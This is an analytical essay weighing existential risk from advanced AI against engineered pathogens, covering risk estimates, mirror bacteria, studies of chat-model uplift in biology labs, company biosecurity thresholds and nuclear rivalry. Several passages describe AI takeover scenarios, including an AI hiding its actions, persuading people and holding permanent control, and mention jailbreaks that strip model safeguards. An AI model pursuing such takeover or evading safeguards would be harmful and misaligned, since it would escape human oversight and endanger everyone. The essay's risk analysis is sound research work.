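Some evidence counts against the first premise. Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw on a large American risk assessment of research on potentially pandemic pathogens, which found deliberate misuse about as dangerous as accidents. That would make *e* about 1, although the assessment concerned pandemics in general. Carey could reply that an accident is much less likely than an attack to produce something that kills everyone, because only an attacker would be trying to.

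The second premise is the hardest to check. Carey thought it too sensitive to debate in public, but leaned towards accepting it because AI seems generally more powerful than biotechnology. Ord's figures, combined with Carey's other two premises, contradict it. If 90 percent of Ord's 10 percent risk from AI is accidental, only 1 percent is deliberate, which is less than a third of his 3.3 percent for engineered pandemics.

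The premise also depends on whether anyone will build a sufficiently powerful AI in that period, and on which technology comes first. Holm points out that humanity can go extinct only once, so what matters is the chance that a given disaster happens first. Suppose that dangerous AI and equally dangerous biotechnology each have a 50 percent chance of arriving first, and that the first to arrive would cause an existential catastrophe 95 percent of the time if it were AI and 50 percent of the time if it were biotechnology. Counting only catastrophes caused by the first to arrive, AI causes one in 47.5 percent of cases and biotechnology in 25 percent, so AI does so about twice as often. These numbers are also invented, and are far higher than most estimates.

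The third premise is more plausible for extinction than for existential catastrophe. Few people want everyone dead, but many have wanted absolute power, and a ruler who used AI to make a dictatorship permanent would cause an existential catastrophe on purpose. This does not support ranking pathogens higher, because more deliberate misuse of AI lowers *s* but raises *k*, and total AI risk goes up. Only a lower risk of accidents would bring the ratio down, so the ranking still depends on how likely an AI is to have harmful goals and the power to act on them, which Ord and Fodor dispute.

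### The case for ranking pathogens level or higher

The usual argument for ranking pathogens higher is that biotechnology is becoming cheaper and easier to use, which makes it more likely to reach someone who wants to cause mass death. Advanced AI, by contrast, has so far come from a handful of companies with enormous budgets, which governments can at least identify. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that many people might kill millions if it were easy. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him but cautions that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

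According to Holm, bioethicists have made the same standard argument about one new technology after another since the 1970s. The argument is that some people are bent on mass destruction and could use disease to cause it, and that an attack is likely because the new technology makes a dangerous pathogen easier and cheaper to produce and easier to hide. Holm accepts that such people exist and that an attack would be terrible, but he doubts the claims about ease, cost and concealment, which he thinks ignore how difficult laboratory work is. The only verified biological attacks aimed at mass casualties, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1993, failed so completely that nobody identified them until police investigated the cult two years later.

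He also doubts that an attack on the scale of a global catastrophe would come without warning. To kill 10 percent of humanity, an attack would have to be about twice as deadly as the 1918 influenza. He thinks a smaller attack would probably succeed first, and governments would then act to make further attacks much harder. This is reasonable if attacks grow gradually in size, but less so for a disease that spreads on its own, because the first successful attack could also be the largest.

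The risk from a large number of amateurs depends on how many steps an attacker has to get right. If there are ten steps and a lone amateur has a 50 percent chance at each, the chance of completing all ten is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1 percent. A well-funded programme with a 90 percent chance at each step would succeed 35 percent of the time, making it as dangerous as about 360 amateurs. Montague (2023) argues that a high-consequence biological threat needs a research programme with a large footprint, and that intelligence agencies should concentrate on finding such programmes. Fodor adds that techniques also spread to people who want to prevent disease, who far outnumber those who want to cause it. Their numbers may not be enough, though, because prevention has to reach nearly everyone in time and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

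Another reason for putting pathogens first is that pandemics have repeatedly killed tens of millions of people, and states have built biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so every claim about its behaviour is an extrapolation.

The same history suggests that disease rarely threatens a whole species. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated the risk from all natural causes together, based on the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. They concluded that the chance of extinction in any year is likely below 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century. Using the longer survival of the genus *Homo* lowers the annual bound to 1 in 870,000. Neither bound covers engineered pathogens, which are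 too new for humanity's long survival to be evidence about them. The long record of pandemics therefore makes another mass-death event plausible, but it is little evidence of whether an engineered pandemic could cause extinction.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* about a kind of organism that could perhaps do so. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and living things almost always use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms, but none exists. The researchers feared that the defences of people, animals and plants would fail against such a bacterium, and that few natural enemies would limit its spread. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms without "compelling evidence for reassurance" (quoted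 in Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*).

Several of the authors had considered mirror organisms a worthwhile long-term goal but changed their minds while studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. One signatory, the biologist George Church, had told a magazine in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. Their change of view carries some weight because it went against their own research interests.

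If the warning is right, it weakens two of the arguments for ranking AI first. A bacterium that lived in the wider environment and damaged crops could threaten survivors long after the first wave of deaths, without deliberately seeking them out. An accidental escape could also be as harmful as a deliberate release, contrary to Carey's first premise.

The danger mirror cells would pose in nature is very uncertain. Speakers disagreed about it at a September 2025 workshop, whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), and one said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking. Participants asked how immune systems would respond, whether natural predators could attack such cells, and whether the cells could survive outside a laboratory. The Straits Times article acknowledges that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could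 use fewer of the nutrients around it, but the original group argued that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive.

Much of the practical debate is about where research should stop, because mirror-image molecules on their own are promising as medicines. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief published by United Nations University, rated the risks of these molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. A British expert meeting in January 2025 had also called for a clear distinction between the two, according to the UK Government's *Mirror life*. Several American funders have since said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports, and an international working group hosted by the Carnegie Endowment is drafting policies to prevent its creation.

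Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) cites expert estimates that it would take another 10 to 30 years to overcome the technical obstacles. It also reports that no group is known to be trying to make a complete mirror organism, although the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes early work in that direction. People can therefore still choose not to create mirror bacteria, and scientists seem more willing to forgo them than AI companies are to forgo superintelligence. Even someone who believes the warning has some reason, then, to keep the risk estimate for pathogens below the one for AI.

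### Attempts to calculate the biological risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the best-known attempt to estimate the risk of human extinction from biological threats. They used three approaches, applying the third separately to terrorism and war, and presented all the results as rough order-of-magnitude guesses. The per-century figures in the table and the yearly figure for the survey are conversions that assume a constant annual rate.

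| Method | Risk of extinction or existential catastrophe per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| The 2008 conference survey | 0.022% | 2.2% |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.0000016% to 0.00008% | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Extrapolation from terrorist attacks | 0.00014% | 0.014% |
| Extrapolation from wars | 0.00005% | 0.005% |

The research estimate starts from the American risk assessment, which put the yearly chance that research in the United States would cause an accidental pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016 to 0.8 percent. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, a number they describe as "somewhat arbitrary".

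The other two estimates use a power law, in which events become rarer at a steady rate as they grow in size. For terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons, the chance that an attack kills more than *n* people is roughly *n*<sup>−0.5</sup>. An attack with ten times as many deaths is only about three times rarer, so most of the expected deaths come from the largest attacks. The formula gives a 0.000014 chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a one in ten chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the annual risk is 0.0000014, or 0.00014 percent. The calculation for war uses an exponent of −0.41 and assumes one new war every two years and a one in ten chance that biological weapons would cause the deaths.

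The weakness of this method is that it extrapolates from small attacks to one a billion times deadlier, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds that far. In the record of 42 bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and they killed five people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the method could also underestimate the risk, because past attacks cannot reflect future technology. They regard their models as conservative for that reason, and argue that great uncertainty about a tiny risk should usually raise the estimate.

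The philosopher David Thorstad thinks neither these figures nor Ord's has adequate support. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he reports his earlier conclusion that Millett and Snyder-Beattie give little credible support even for their low estimates. Ord's figure is about 175 times their two power-law figures combined, and Thorstad searched Ord's chapter for an argument that could justify the difference.

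Thorstad found that Ord mostly offers facts that sceptics already accept. Ord describes laboratory accidents, but the thousand-page American risk assessment of such accidents modelled at most 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk. Ord notes that the Soviet weapons programme had 9,000 scientists, but leaves out an expert's judgement that in 20 years it produced nothing that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord also asks what will happen when biotechnology has spread enough for groups like Aum Shinrikyo to create a pandemic. Thorstad answers that a question is not an argument, and he disputes that the cult wanted to destroy humanity.

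Thorstad's criticism shows that Ord has not made a public case for 1 in 30, but not that the true figure is low. One reader objected that biotechnology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet. Thorstad also relies on a claim that most experts are sceptical, for which he cites fairly few studies and panels. People who worry about engineered pathogens often keep their reasons private for fear of helping an attacker, and Thorstad says he has had trouble getting anyone to tell him directly what the threat is. Such secrecy may be wise, but outsiders then have to take the high estimates largely on trust.

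Fodor's own estimate for engineered pandemics multiplies five probabilities. He gives a 1 percent chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible, 10 percent that making one becomes feasible within a century, 20 percent that somebody makes and releases it, 10 percent that public health measures fail, and 10 percent that medicine fails. The product is 0.0002 percent. He argues, among other things, that changing one property of an organism tends to weaken others, and that such a weapon would be hard to test without attracting attention.

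Because Fodor multiplies five uncertain numbers, modest changes to them can greatly change the result. Tripling each one multiplies the result by 243, to about 0.05 percent, which equals his estimate for AI. The first number matters most. Anyone persuaded by the warning about mirror bacteria might put it at 50 percent, which would make the result 0.01 percent, the same as the superforecasters' median. Fodor also counts only extinction for pathogens but includes lasting subjection for AI, so his estimate that the AI risk is 250 times as large is probably too high.

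There is also a statistical reason to distrust the estimate for whichever risk ranks first. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) discusses the optimiser's curse, the tendency of ranked lists to overrate the items at the top. Suppose that ten dangers each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and that each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one danger is estimated at 1 in 100 is 1 − (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 99.9 percent, and any danger with that estimate will top the list purely by luck. The effect is stronger when the estimates are more uncertain.

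This is a reason to lower the high estimates for both AI and engineered pathogens, but probably not to rank pathogens above AI. Ord's and Fodor's estimates differ by a factor of 200 for AI and about 17,000 for pathogens. If greater disagreement suggests greater error, a correction should reduce the estimate for pathogens more than the one for AI.

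## How far AI raises biological and other risks

Most estimates treat AI and engineered pathogens as separate dangers, but a pandemic caused with AI's help would belong to both. Counting it twice overstates the total risk. If forecasters count it only once, whether they put it under AI or pathogens can change which danger ranks first.

The invented figures below give the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century, split by whether AI helps cause it and whether a pathogen does the damage.

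| | A pathogen does the damage | Something else does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to cause it | 2% | 4% |
| AI does not help | 3% | left out |

The three figures add up to 9 percent. Forecasters who consider each danger separately will put AI at 6 percent and pathogens at 5 percent, which add up to 11 percent because the shared 2 percent is counted twice. Which danger ranks higher depends on how the shared cases are classified. AI risk is twice the pathogen risk, at 6 percent to 3, if they count as AI risk, but pathogens rank first, at 5 percent to 4, if they count as biological risk.

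Ord's ranking could change in the same way. He puts the risk from unaligned AI at 10 percent and the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3 percent. If more than a third of the AI risk took the form of a pandemic, and none of that was already included in the 3.3 percent, counting it as biological risk instead would rank pathogens above AI.

One rough calculation put the biological share of AI risk at almost half. It used Metaculus forecasts for the different causes of a global catastrophe, which added up to 132 percent. The person who made it treated the extra 32 points as overlap between causes and guessed that about half of the 27 percent for biology also involved AI, but found the answer suspiciously high. The forecasts may exceed 100 percent only because different people answered the different questions.

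David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, thinks half is far too high. He accepts that AI short of superintelligence could help sophisticated groups make biological weapons, but says such groups are few and would still face security measures and the difficulty of the biology. The same tools would also speed up defences. He thinks it very implausible that anyone would create something ten times worse than natural diseases. A superintelligence, however, could exploit so many of humanity's weaknesses that blocking biological attacks would make little difference.

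The warning about mirror bacteria counts against Manheim's claim about natural diseases, at least in the longer term. His point about superintelligence is stronger, and it means that the share of AI risk that involves biology is a poor guide to how much of that risk better biosecurity could prevent. Even if most AI takeovers involved a pathogen, an AI that could not use one might succeed by other means.

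Labels also don't show how much difference the AI made. Some of the pandemics in the shared cell of the table would have happened without AI, because the people responsible didn't need it. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

In *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, Stewart distinguishes chat models, which might help an attacker plan and solve technical problems, from biological design tools, which are narrower systems trained on biological data. Chat models could enable more people to cause an outbreak. Design tools matter more for extinction risk because they could help experts create a pathogen worse than any found in nature. AI could also raise the risk without directly helping an attacker, by speeding up biological research and bringing advanced methods to more laboratories.

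### Chat models and novices

Early studies looked at whether chat models helped people write plans for a biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students without scientific training used the models to do this. RAND, an American research organisation, then ran a better-controlled study with 45 people. It randomly assigned groups to use either the internet and a chat model or the internet alone. The groups with a chat model did not produce significantly better plans.

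Tests of the models' own knowledge gave more worrying results. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, 172 of which require images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

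By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top virologists on the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The report also surveys 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The experts' median was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched the best team of virologists on the test. Most participants had expected AI to reach that level only after 2030.

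The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular living virus, their median estimate was 1.25 percent a year. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI would add. But this scenario also required the leading models to stay proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove the protections. Stewart expects some developers to publish models with no safeguards.

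*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a simple model based on past cases and expert judgement. If AI enabled an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a fairly complex pathogen, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. In the model, this means 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which would be a terrible disaster but far short of a global catastrophe.

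All these forecasts depend on whether a model's knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. The largest test of this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

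The trial's main measure of success was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chat models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

People with chat models did better on other measures. They had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with chat models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

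Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chat models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without chat models and 40 percent with them. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against very large uplift from those models for beginners, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect.

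Even a small gain could matter if it applied to every step of a long project. If AI made success at each step 1.4 times as likely, the lone amateur with a 50 percent chance at each of ten steps would complete them all 2.8 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent. The trial showed little sign of gains multiplying like this. Independent gains of 1.4 on each of the three core tasks would make success on all three 2.7 times as likely, but the statistical model's estimate was 1.3, again with a wide interval. The chat models often gave wrong information on one of the core tasks, so they did not help equally at every step.

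The work was easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or combine the tasks into one project. The trial's results may also understate what AI can do. Participants had only four hours of training in using chat models, and two in five of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for one to examine. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

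Later research has found much larger gains on tasks done at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites a study in which novices with chat models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), claims that chat models can enable people with limited biological training to perform at or above expert level. The review still relied on the 2025 trial for novices' work in a physical laboratory.

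Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why knowledge might not carry over to the laboratory. Experts write the test questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Laboratory work also involves skills that are easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chat model. If the first explanation is right, people with some biological training may gain more than complete beginners. The trial could not test this because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience.

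The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 percent of people without chat models and 27 percent of people with them would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were the closest, at 8 and 16 percent.

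Learning the result changed their view of the overall danger only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when they were asked to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25 percent of people with chat models succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the chat-model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

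The earlier survey's estimate of 1.5 percent, which assumed that AI had matched top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, now looks doubtful. o3 had done so before the second panel gave its forecasts, yet that panel's starting median was 0.3 percent, the same as the first panel's estimate without the assumption. The comparison is loose because the panels had different members and used slightly different definitions of an outbreak. Still, forecasters seem to have been less alarmed by a high test score after a model had achieved it than when it was hypothetical.

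### What the companies' thresholds mean

AI companies test new models partly to decide what safeguards to add before release. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models* says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold. Anthropic also treats the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

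This does not contradict the laboratory trial, because the thresholds apply to newer models and rest on the company's judgement of its own tests. A model can reach CB-1 without evidence that novices who use it succeed in a laboratory. The public may also be unable to use all of a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes one model released in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is available for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

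CB-2 is about new weapons and much more capable users. According to MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to create and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace that expertise. MCNAIR points out that this conclusion depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, for an earlier model.

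The wording of the threshold has also changed. An earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The newer version requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold appears higher, since a model could substantially help a moderately resourced team without replacing the world's best specialists. A model found to be below CB-2 could therefore still give considerable help to people who are already experts.

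### Design tools, new viruses and scientific progress

Far fewer studies measure how much specialised design tools help experts. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed more than 1,100 publicly available biological AI tools and examined 57 of the most advanced more closely. They rated 13 as "red", a high priority for measures to reduce the risk. Eight of the 13 are open source, and only 3 percent of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025, according to Stewart. The ratings describe potential for misuse and don't measure how much more an expert could achieve with a tool than without it.

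Chat models may make these tools available to people who could not have used them alone. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether chat models could operate protein design tools and concluded that the best ones can reduce the expertise needed for significant parts of the work. But it did not measure uplift directly by comparing people with and without the models' help, and left that comparison to future studies.

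In 2025, a team at Stanford University reported in a preprint that it had used AI to design new viruses that could infect and kill a common bacterium. The work drew wide attention in August 2026. It shows that AI can help design a working virus, which may be useful in medicine. It does not show that AI can design a virus that infects people, which Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* describes as many steps further off. It also does not show that a novice could repeat the work, because experts carried it out and it still took a lot of manual laboratory work. Manheim told Axios that AI does not remove the need to check some things physically.

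Ashish Jha, who coordinated the US government's COVID-19 response under President Biden, agrees that many barriers remain. He doubts they will last another five years, given how many people work in the field. This is a fair reason not to treat today's limits as permanent, but the number of researchers alone does not show how hard the remaining problems are.

Jha is most worried about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. A former American health official quoted by Axios noted that the number of laboratories doing risky research has grown, regardless of AI. If AI makes such research faster and more successful, accidents could become more likely, and the chat-model safeguards that the surveyed experts thought so effective would do little to prevent them. Better biology also helps people defend themselves, so the net effect of general scientific progress is hard to estimate.

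### Could AI cause extinction by other means?

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or a deliberate change to the climate, but not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

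The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. It considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, although a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and to cause extinction an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but that deliberately producing large amounts of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could leave nowhere habitable.

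Vermeer says that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. He thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

He also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, meaning that extinction would take sustained effort by something trying to cause it. This is compatible with Carey's assumption that most AI risk is accidental, because Carey's accidents include an AI with an aim its developers never intended.

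The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control without killing nearly everyone. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. Once in permanent control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it needed. The group also points out that a superintelligence might not limit itself to the three methods RAND chose.

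The objection about control is sound for existential risk, but the Dutch example is less convincing as evidence that a loss of control would be permanent, because the Netherlands was freed within five years with outside help. People under a worldwide AI takeover could expect no such help, but the AI would also have to hold power for far longer than any occupying army has. RAND's work remains useful on the narrower question of extinction because it identifies what an AI would need to cause it.

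### Rivalry between states and the risk of nuclear war

AI could also make nuclear war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would raise the risk of war by speeding up the automation of weapons and leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some states might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised not to, but a weak state that feared losing its arsenal might see automation as a way to guarantee retaliation.

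Uncertainty about each side's strength is another danger. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure, so two rivals could each believe they would probably win a war. AI might also help one side find the other's submarines and mobile launchers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains why this could undermine deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate. If a state thought its weapons might not survive a first strike, it would have reason to keep them ready for immediate launch and to react to ambiguous warnings.

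A rival might also attack before the other side's superintelligence was ready. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents this as a dilemma for any government that wants to win the race. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might use force to stop it. If it could not, the winner would not gain a decisive military advantage, and there would be much less to gain from racing. The argument is strongest if governments race only for military dominance, but they might also race for economic gains or to avoid being second.

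People have considered such attacks before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American leaders thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack in either case, so these are also precedents for restraint.

Four RAND researchers gave more weight to that restraint in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They examined six ways AI could lead to war, including preventive attacks, accidents and bad advice from AI systems, and concluded that none was likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight adds protection. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect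 nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, but they answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to fire. This is a serious reply, because leaders have to act on what they believe at the time.

AI could make such mistakes more or less common. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might help monitor arms control agreements and be less prone than people to emotional errors. But in a simulation described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in a crisis, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. No model gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

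The simulation shows how particular models behaved in a game with no real consequences. It cannot show whether governments would give such systems control, or how far a leader would follow their advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical of this line of research and links the fear of AI launching missiles to a familiar idea from film and television. But rivalry over AI, or advice from it, could still contribute to a human decision to go to war.

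How much this added risk matters depends on whether the concern is extinction or mass death. As an illustration, if AI rivalry doubled the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, which Ord puts at 0.1 percent, the increase would be only a hundredth of his figure for unaligned AI. But if it doubled the risk of a global catastrophe from nuclear war, which the tournament superforecasters put at 4 percent, the increase would be nearly twice the risk they expected from AI itself. Their 4 percent may already include some effect from AI.

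## From size to priority: timing, neglect and what extra effort buys

A donor who accepts that AI is the larger danger may still have good reason to give the next dollar to biosecurity, because money can sometimes lower the total chance of catastrophe more by reducing a smaller risk. People in effective altruism usually compare causes by scale (how bad the problem is), tractability (how much of it extra effort can remove) and neglectedness (how few people are working on it). Timing complicates the comparison, because one danger may arrive first and change the other.

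### Does the earlier danger deserve priority?

One conjecture is that the danger that comes first deserves the most weight. On this view, synthetic biology is simpler than AI, so a pathogen capable of causing extinction could arrive long before a superintelligence. Suppose that each danger on its own would cause extinction with probability 0.9, and that pathogens threaten humanity in the first half of the century and AI in the second. Pathogens then cause extinction with probability 0.9. AI can do so only if humanity survives the pathogens, so its share is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Pathogens account for ten times as much of the total probability of 0.99 as AI does, so on this view treating AI as the main danger wastes resources.

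The sums are correct, but the conclusion does not follow. Humanity has to get through both dangers, and its chance of doing so is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Removing either the pathogens or the AI would raise that to 10 percent, and halving either risk would raise it to 5.5 percent. The order of the dangers determines which one would cause extinction, but it does not affect the value of preventing either. Holm is right that humanity can go extinct only once, but that is a poor guide to spending.

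The example also shows that reducing either risk makes reducing the other more valuable. Removing the first danger adds 9 percentage points to the chance of survival, and then removing the second adds 90, because preventing a pathogen catastrophe improves the chance of survival only slightly if AI will probably destroy the world anyway. This effect is small at the much lower risk levels in most published estimates.

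The order of the threats can matter. If the pathogen threat came in 2040 and the AI threat in 2070, removing the first would give people thirty more years even if the second proved fatal. That is a large benefit to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, and people could use the extra years to work on AI. Protection against the earlier danger also has to be ready sooner. One danger may also affect the other, since AI could help an attacker or help prevent disease.

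### What a cut in each risk is worth

Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics can be used to show how much size should count, though the calculation here is not his. If the two risks are independent, humanity's chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.967, or 87 percent. Cutting the AI risk by a tenth, from 10 to 9 percent, would raise that chance by 0.97 percentage points. Cutting the pandemic risk by a tenth, from 3.33 to 3 percent, would raise it by 0.30 points. The same proportional cut is therefore worth about 3.2 times as much for AI.

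In general, if *a* is the risk from AI and *b* the risk from engineered pathogens, the ratio is

[*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)].

This is a break-even ratio. With Ord's figures, a dollar is better spent on biological work only if it would cut biological risk by more than 3.2 times the proportion by which it would cut AI risk. The gain from biological work is also limited, since eliminating the risk from engineered pandemics would add 3 percentage points, as much as cutting AI risk by just under a third.

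Other estimates give very different ratios. The tournament superforecasters' median forecasts give a ratio of 38 for extinction but only 2.7 for a global catastrophe. A donor who trusts these forecasts therefore needs much less persuading to fund biosecurity if they care about preventing mass death even when it doesn't lead to extinction.

### When each danger might arrive

Nobody knows when AI will become capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, and the uncertainty covers decades. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for "transformative AI", by which he meant systems that were capable of taking over the world and had at least doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. He thought it unlikely that the technology would arrive in nine months, a timeline he associated with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo,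 but he could not rule it out. He also wanted some work to be useful even if the technology came after 2040.

Estimates for dangerous biology are scarcer and no more certain. The experts whom Ireland cites think the technical obstacles to mirror bacteria will take another 10 to 30 years to overcome, so such organisms might become possible between about 2036 and 2056. That range starts close to Ord's median for AI. The two dates are also linked, because if AI doubled the pace of science, twenty years of remaining research would take ten.

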